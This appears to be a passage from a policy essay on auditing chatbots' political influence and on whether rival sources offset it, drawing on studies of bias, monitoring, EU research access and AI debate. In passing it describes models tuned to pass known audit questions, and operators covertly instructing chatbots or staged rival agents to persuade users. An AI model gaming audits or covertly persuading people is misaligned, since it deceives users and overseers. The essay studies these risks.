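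Developers have far more conversations to study than any outside researcher. Anthropic's Clio, which Tamkin and colleagues described in 2024, lets the company look for patterns in conversations without staff reading each one. A Claude model first summarises features of each conversation, such as its topic, and leaves out private details. Software then groups similar summaries, and Claude writes a title and description for each group. Clio discards groups with too few users or conversations, and Claude checks the remaining descriptions for anything that could identify someone. In a test on artificial conversations with known topics, Clio recovered the mix of topics with 94% accuracy.

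Later Anthropic studies used similar methods to examine influence as well as topics. *Values in the Wild* (Huang et al., 2025) examined about 308,000 conversations that called for some judgement and found that Claude strongly supported the user's own values in 28% of them and strongly resisted them in 3%. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma et al., 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations and found that about one in 1,300 had a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. Volunteers' accounts would be a poor way to find something so rare, because even 576 conversations would contain fewer than one case on average. These unflattering findings suggest that Anthropic does not publish only good news, but outsiders can't tell what else it looked for.

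OpenAI's main report on political bias, from October 2025, relied mostly on test questions. The company wrote about 500 of them on 100 topics, with wording that ranged from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A model graded the answers for five faults, such as presenting a political opinion as the chatbot's own or covering one side more fully. Bias appeared mostly in answers to emotionally charged questions. OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of real traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers showed any sign of political bias.

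An outside test of a later model gives a very different impression. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, the Washington Post found that GPT-5.5 gave exclusively left-leaning answers in 80% of cases. Even Arya, which the right-wing platform Gab says it built on "conservative principles", gave left-leaning arguments twelve times as often as right-leaning ones.

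Both figures could be correct. OpenAI's 0.01% is a share of all answers, including recipes and computer code, whereas the Post counted only answers to political questions. OpenAI and the Post also tested different models and defined bias differently. But someone who saw only OpenAI's figure would think political slant was almost nonexistent, and OpenAI chose how to define bias and which answers to count.

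### Outside access and the European rules

In *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (2026), Metaxa and Engler argue that even good one-off audits are not enough. Models change without notice, many answers disappear, and nobody can find out later how a chatbot would have answered a question it wasn't asked at the time. They want independent researchers to put the same questions to many models every day or week and keep the answers. Their project, AI Watchman, does this weekly for hundreds of topics. In September 2025, while the Texas legislature was debating a bill on abortion medication, it recorded a rise in GPT-5's refusals to answer prompts about abortion. Refusals returned to normal a week later. Metaxa and Engler acknowledge that this does not prove a deliberate policy change, but without the weekly record nobody outside OpenAI would have known to ask whether there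 had been one.

Such monitoring is expensive, partly because researchers need to repeat each prompt 15 to 25 times to get a reliable result. It can also be legally risky, since some social media companies have taken legal action to discourage public-interest research. Metaxa and Engler therefore propose public funding and a legal safe harbour to protect researchers who audit AI systems, though neither would give them access to real conversations.

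The European Union's Digital Services Act might help researchers audit what chatbots tell people in private. It places extra duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine. Hajdari (2026), in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*, calls this a first for an AI chatbot. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply (European Commission, *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*, 2026), so researchers could not yet use these rules against the company during the midterm season or at the end of 2026.

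*What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains the two kinds of access that Article 40 of the act offers. Under Article 40(4), researchers vetted by a national regulator can request data to study "systemic risks", which include harm to elections and public debate. AlgorithmWatch is already using it to investigate whether Google's AI summaries draw readers away from news sites. Article 40(12) gives a wider group of researchers a right to data that is publicly accessible on the service. That is useful on a social network, where many posts are public, but a chatbot's private answers are not, so Article 40(4) matters most for auditing them.

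It is still unclear whether Article 40(4) covers ordinary chats. The Commission based its decision on ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU, but many conversations don't involve a web search. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that the Commission designated Snapchat's social network but not its messaging service. They see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess, which would also strengthen researchers' claim to data about it. Until regulators or courts settle this, researchers might get data about a resident's question on the tram if ChatGPT searched the web to answer it, but not if it answered from its training.

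### Privacy and who checks the auditor

Users have good reasons to object to outsiders reading their conversations. Deleting a user's messages is not enough to protect her privacy, because ChatGPT may repeat private details in its replies. She may also ask fewer questions if she thinks an official could read them. Vetting researchers can help guard against carelessness, but a government that could search millions of political conversations would be more dangerous than most biases in a chatbot's answers.

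These objections apply to reading individual conversations, which an auditor may not need to do. Researchers could write the analysis and have the company run it on its own servers, with an independent engineer checking that it did so properly. The company would release only totals, which might show that 80% of answers about the tram mentioned the ten minutes saved and 45% mentioned the forty dollars. As with Clio, a minimum group size would stop the totals from identifying anyone, but it would also hide some rare harms.

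Totals from company logs are better for detecting a political slant that affects all users than for detecting personalisation. To find out whether answers mirror users' politics, an auditor has to know what each user's politics are. The Princeton researchers asked volunteers, but a company would have to infer them from private conversations, and European law treats political opinions as especially sensitive data. It therefore makes sense to study personalisation with volunteers and use company records to look for a common slant.

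Companies cannot consistently cite privacy as a reason to refuse all outside access to chatbot conversations, since outsiders already hold large collections of them. *What AI models are saying to voters ahead of the midterms*, a page from Evertune, which sells marketing services, advertises data from more than 150 million real user conversations. The page is not evidence that those users understood how others would use their conversations. But it would be strange if marketers could study what people ask chatbots about politics while vetted researchers could not.

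An auditor can also be biased, starting with what they count as neutral. Using human judges does not remove this problem. In a study reported by Stanford GSB, more than 10,000 Americans rated answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. Both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models as leaning left on 18 of the questions, but Republicans saw a stronger slant. This agreement is some evidence of a real lean, though it could also mean that the best-supported answer happens to favour one side. Metaxa and Engler cite research in which training models to be truthful made them lean left.

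Under the Digital Services Act, large platforms must pay for a yearly independent audit, and they choose the auditor, who may be lenient in the hope of being hired again. A developer that knows the test questions can also train its model to answer them well, much as Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to run cleanly during emissions tests. Auditors can reduce this risk by keeping the questions secret until they have used them. If they then publish the questions, answers and scoring rules, a group that disagrees about what is neutral can score the same answers again. This seems better than searching for an auditor everyone trusts, because auditors, like critics of a newspaper, don't have to be neutral if others can check their evidence.

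### Whether audits can replace publicity

Publicity helps keep a broadcaster honest partly because anyone can document a pattern in what it publishes. Audits could document patterns in what chatbots say, and in some ways do it better. The Princeton researchers could compare the answer a user got with the one she would have got without the chatbot's memory, whereas nobody can find out what a newspaper would have written for a different readership. Unlike an ad library, an audit doesn't need a fixed text. A developer that expected regular audits would also have a reason to look for a slant before someone else found it.

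Publicity also lets an opponent answer a claim in front of roughly the same audience before people act on it. Audits do this poorly. The Princeton team finished collecting answers on election day and published its results six days later, which was fast for research but too late to inform any voter. Weekly monitoring would be quick enough to catch a common error during a campaign, but it would not catch an argument that a chatbot built around one resident's circumstances.

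Audits can make a developer accountable for its model's general behaviour, which answers much of the objection that nobody can check a chatbot's influence. But they cannot give each user a reply to what the chatbot told her. If an audit found that a chatbot usually left out the tram's cost of forty dollars a year, the tram's opponents could publish that figure, but they would not know which residents had decided without it.

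## Other models, regenerated answers and other sources as rival voices

A resident who suspects that a chatbot has given her only one side of the tram argument can check without waiting for an audit. She can have the chatbot answer again, ask it for the case against the tram, open another chatbot, search the web or ring her sister. Holbert could do none of this while Ohralik sat in her living room. If these options count as rival voices, chatbot users have many. How much they help depends on whether they are independent of the first answer and whether users consult them.

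In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman showed that opposing frames can cancel each other's effects. A frame is a way of presenting an issue that emphasises one consideration over others. In one experiment, people read about a proposal to limit a city's growth. A frame in favour stressed the open space it would save, and a frame against stressed its economic costs. Each moved opinion when people read it alone, but people who read both ended up roughly where they would have been if they had read neither. Weak arguments, such as the claim that voters know too little to decide the matter, had little effect against strong ones, even when repeated, and sometimes helped the other side.

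Opposing messages cancel out when they are about equally strong and reach the same person. They are also more likely to cancel out if they arrive together. In a 2010 paper, Chong and Druckman found that when time passed between two opposing messages, many people favored the more recent one.

### The same model again

Most chatbots have a button that replaces an answer with a new one. The same model produces the new answer from the same instructions and memory of the user, so the two answers differ only through randomness in how the model generates text.

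In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured how much variety this randomness produces. They gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. They used software to score how similar the answers were in meaning, with 1 for a perfect match. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request averaged above 0.8, whereas randomly paired answers from the whole collection scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

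Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that random pairs are too easy a comparison, because two answers to the same request share a subject and much of their vocabulary even if their ideas differ. Among pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, 20% to 32% scored above 0.8 for similarity. The original study's pairs did so two to three times as often, so some real repetition remains. Neither team measured how similar people's answers would be.

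Neither team measured political slant. But if a model is disposed to put the ten minutes saved before the forty dollars, each new answer comes from that same disposition. Regenerating may even mislead the resident, who could mistake five matching answers for five independent opinions.

Asking for the other side is much better, because it changes what the model has to write. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably made answers more varied. But Mill argued in *On Liberty* that people should hear objections from those who believe them and defend them in earnest. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) similarly reports that language models argued more persuasively for a side that matched their own stated position. A model that leans towards the tram may therefore write a weak case against it, which Chong and Druckman's results suggest can be worse than no case at all.

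An operator can control both sides of an exchange between AI agents. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) reports an experiment with 480 people in Japan in which a second AI agent objected to a persuading agent's claims and then agreed with them. Participants tended to be persuaded too. The second agent's instructions made it part of the persuasion, even though it looked like a rival voice.

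### A second chatbot

The first operator doesn't control another company's chatbot, but that chatbot may still give much the same answer. Jiang and colleagues found average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82 between different models' answers. Asked to advertise phone cases, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o both produced the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our". The researchers suggest that companies may share training data or train on text from other models, and they warn that combining several models may not produce real diversity.

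Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the metaphor test with 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. About 80% of the answers compared time to a river. But time drew some of the least varied answers of the twelve subjects they tried, and they conclude that the published evidence does not establish a "hivemind", though there may be one.

Some models differ sharply on politics. When Convovo forced models to choose candidates, an OpenAI model nearly always picked the Democrat and Grok nearly always picked the Republican. Yet the Washington Post found that most major chatbots lean left on political questions. A user who moves from ChatGPT to Grok may therefore get an opposing view, while one who picks a second chatbot at random may encounter the same lean again.

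Factual errors can also spread from one chatbot to another. For *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026), the Post asked six chatbots for guides to the midterms, using addresses in every US county. Of more than 3,000 guides, 48% did not say which congressional district the address was in, and 22% of the rest named the wrong one. Claude and Amazon's Alexa+ were wrong for more than one address in five. ChatGPT, Google's AI Mode and Perplexity were wrong least often, but only because they usually named no district. A voter who consulted two chatbots would often have been unable to check one's answer against the other's.

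Schaul and Duncan traced some of the errors to voter-guide websites that AI appeared to have written. ChatGPT put Burke County, Georgia, in the wrong district after citing a site whose owner described himself as "just a guy with a laptop". Another site, made largely with AI tools, was among the chatbots' top sources. If two chatbots rely on the same faulty page, their answers will match and the mistake will seem confirmed. The test measured accuracy, not slant, but a cost estimate for the tram could spread in the same way.

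### How many people look elsewhere

About half of American adults use chatbots, and about 42% of those users search for information with them, according to a February 2026 Pew survey cited in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026). Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026) reports that 44% of all adults ever use ChatGPT, 24% Gemini, 17% Copilot, 14% Meta AI, 8% Grok and 6% Claude. Together, these figures imply that nearly a fifth of adults use both ChatGPT and Gemini, and that the average user has tried more than two chatbots.

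A person who uses two chatbots may not ask both of them the same question. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Leads as Consumers Build Their Own AI Toolkits* reports that people switch between chatbots by task. Someone who asks ChatGPT about elections and Gemini about recipes, for example, gets political answers from only one of the two.

Across 27 countries and territories, only 4% of people say they always or often click from a chatbot to the original source, compared with 19% for search engines, according to The Decoder. Press Gazette gives 42% from the same research, but only among people who use chatbots for news, with a range from 26% in Denmark to 56% in South Korea. The 4% and 42% figures are consistent if about a tenth of respondents get news from chatbots. *Unreliable AI answers are ‘good enough’ for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that one in four ChatGPT users in Britain say they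 click through to links. That study comes from a trade body for publishers, who lose money when people do not click.

People may also overstate how careful they are. In the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025*, many said they verify AI answers, especially on health or politics. Even those who click through to a source usually see a page the chatbot chose. The resident can catch an invented figure by reading that page, but won't learn from it that the chatbot left out the opponents' estimate.

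A web search is more independent, because competing pages appear side by side, at least below any AI summary. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) provides some evidence from shopping of how much this matters. After talking to a chatbot that promoted sponsored products, 61.2% of people chose one, compared with about 22% of those who used a search page with sponsored listings, though both groups could have picked something else. When the researchers labelled the sponsored products and told chatbot users that some products would be promoted, 55.5% still chose one.

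Talking to other people is the oldest check. Badouard (2026), in *IA, dis-moi pour qui voter* ("AI, tell me who to vote for"), recalls that in the 1950s the sociologists Elihu Katz and Paul Lazarsfeld found that media influence was mostly indirect. "Opinion leaders" followed the news, and their friends and relatives formed views by discussing it with them. The resident's sister may play this role, provided she did not get her own view from the same chatbot. But in the contest between AI and human persuaders, ordinary people had just over a third of the AI's effect, so a friend of average skill might leave most of the chatbot's influence in place. Those persuaders were strangers typing to strangers, however, and people may give a sister's word more weight.

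### What a rival does to the average

Suppose a one-sided conversation shifts support for the tram by 10 percentage points, and hearing an equally strong opponent cancels that shift. If a share s of the listeners also hear the opponent, the average shift is 10(1 − s) points. For example, it is 7.5 points if one listener in four hears the opponent.

This assumes that the second source argues the other way, but an independent source need not. A second chatbot with an unrelated slant is as likely to favour the tram as to oppose it. Let ρ be the correlation between the two slants, which is −1 for an exact opponent, 0 for an unrelated source and 1 for an identical one. The second source would then shift a listener by 10ρ points on average if she heard it alone. If she gives both sources equal weight, she moves by the average of the two shifts, which is 5(1 + ρ). Across all listeners:

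average shift = 10(1 − s) + 5s(1 + ρ) = 10 − 5s(1 − ρ)

| Second source | 5% consult it | 25% consult it | 50% consult it | Everyone consults it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact opponent (ρ = −1) | 9.50 | 7.50 | 5.00 | 0.00 |
| Unrelated slant (ρ = 0) | 9.75 | 8.75 | 7.50 | 5.00 |
| Similar slant (ρ = 0.8) | 9.95 | 9.75 | 9.50 | 9.00 |
| Identical slant (ρ = 1) | 10.00 | 10.00 | 10.00 | 10.00 |

A regenerated answer belongs near the bottom row, and a second chatbot could belong in any of the others. The 0.8 is only illustrative, because the similarity scores in the hivemind study do not measure slant. In the table, a second source achieves little if it has a similar slant, even if everybody consults it, or if hardly anybody consults it, even if it is a perfect opponent.

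Rivals probably have a smaller effect than the table suggests, because the people who check are likely to be those who already doubted the chatbot, rather than those it persuaded most. If a quarter of listeners consult an exact opponent, but the chatbot had moved them by only 4 points, the average shift falls from 10 points to 9 rather than to 7.5.

### Two AIs in front of one person

Researchers have also tested supplying a rival voice, so that people don't have to look for one. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge whether claims about the disease were true. In some sessions, a single GPT-4o adviser argued for an assigned answer, which was right about half the time. In others, two GPT-4o advisers argued opposite sides for three rounds,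 and the participant could question either.

After the debates, 70.1% of judgements were correct, compared with 60.0% after sessions with a single adviser. People with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of sessions with a single adviser and 8.6% of sessions with a debate. For sceptics, the debate's advantage of 4.7 points could have been due to chance.

The averages hide what the opponent contributed. Combining the subgroup results that Rahman and colleagues report gives a clearer picture:

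| What participants heard | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| One adviser, arguing for the right answer | 61.9% | 83.9% |
| One adviser, arguing for the wrong answer | 60.9% | 37.4% |
| Two advisers, arguing opposite sides | 63.2% | 70.1% |

Hearing an opponent protected people from a false case, but left them less accurate than hearing only a true one. If the opposing messages had cancelled out, accuracy would have stayed at about 63%, so the debate seems to have helped people judge the evidence a little.

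*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern on less familiar subjects, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. After people read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, the share with the right answer rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. A single adviser produced no improvement, with 51.3% correct before and 48.8% after. The evidence is weaker than these figures suggest, because the debate group started lower and had more room to improve. The five experiments with people had only 507 participants in total, so the difference between the two final figures could be chance.

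In both studies, the opponents were copies of one model. A rival voice can therefore come from the same company, as long as it is told to oppose the first and has an equal chance to speak. The resident who asks her chatbot for the other side gets some of this benefit, but she has to think to ask, and the model hasn't been told to try to win.

A system can also add missing arguments without staging a debate. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) reports two experiments, with 1,786 and 2,611 people, in which groups of four or five discussed the use of AI in healthcare. At set intervals, a bot introduced arguments that nobody in the group had raised. This widened the range of arguments discussed, even when the researchers labelled the bot as an AI.

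### Whether an available rival is enough

Defenders of chatbots can point out that people tolerate a partisan newspaper because its readers could buy another one, even though most don't. On this view, it is enough that the resident could open Grok or ring her sister, and whether she does is up to her.

A rival can also protect people who never consult it. If a few users compare chatbots and publish what they find, a chatbot's maker may fix a fault for everyone, much as a few careful shoppers keep a shop's prices down for the rest. After the Post's reporters contacted them, OpenAI and Amazon appeared to change how their chatbots handled requests for voter guides. This works better for errors anyone can look up, such as a wrong district, than for a mild slant, which the users who like it have no reason to report.

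The comparison with newspapers leaves out how rival voices reach people. The tram's opponents can send a resident a leaflet she did not ask for, but they cannot answer an argument that an AI made to her in private, because they never saw it. To find a reply, she would have to suspect that something was missing and look for it. A reader who buys a partisan paper usually knows its politics, and so knows there is another side to find.

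Access to rival voices also does not excuse deception, as the case of the hidden Reddit accounts showed. If an operator secretly instructs a chatbot to promote the tram, the resident has grounds for complaint even if she later hears the opponents' arguments and returns to her original view.

The existence of other chatbots therefore answers the objection about missing rivals only for users who know they may be hearing one side and can easily reach a source that presents the other. For everyone else, it reduces the average effect, but probably only slightly. A developer can do far more by including the other side in the answer itself, because every user would then hear it at the moment when opposing messages best cancel each other out.

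Doing this on every subject would be a mistake, because people did best when they heard only a true case. Michael Hand's rule for teachers is roughly the right way to decide when to do it. A chatbot should simply answer a question that the evidence settles. On an open question, such as whether the tram is worth its cost, it should give the best argument on each side and link to a page that the tram's opponents wrote themselves. The resident may ignore the link, just as she may throw away their leaflet, but she will know that they have an answer.
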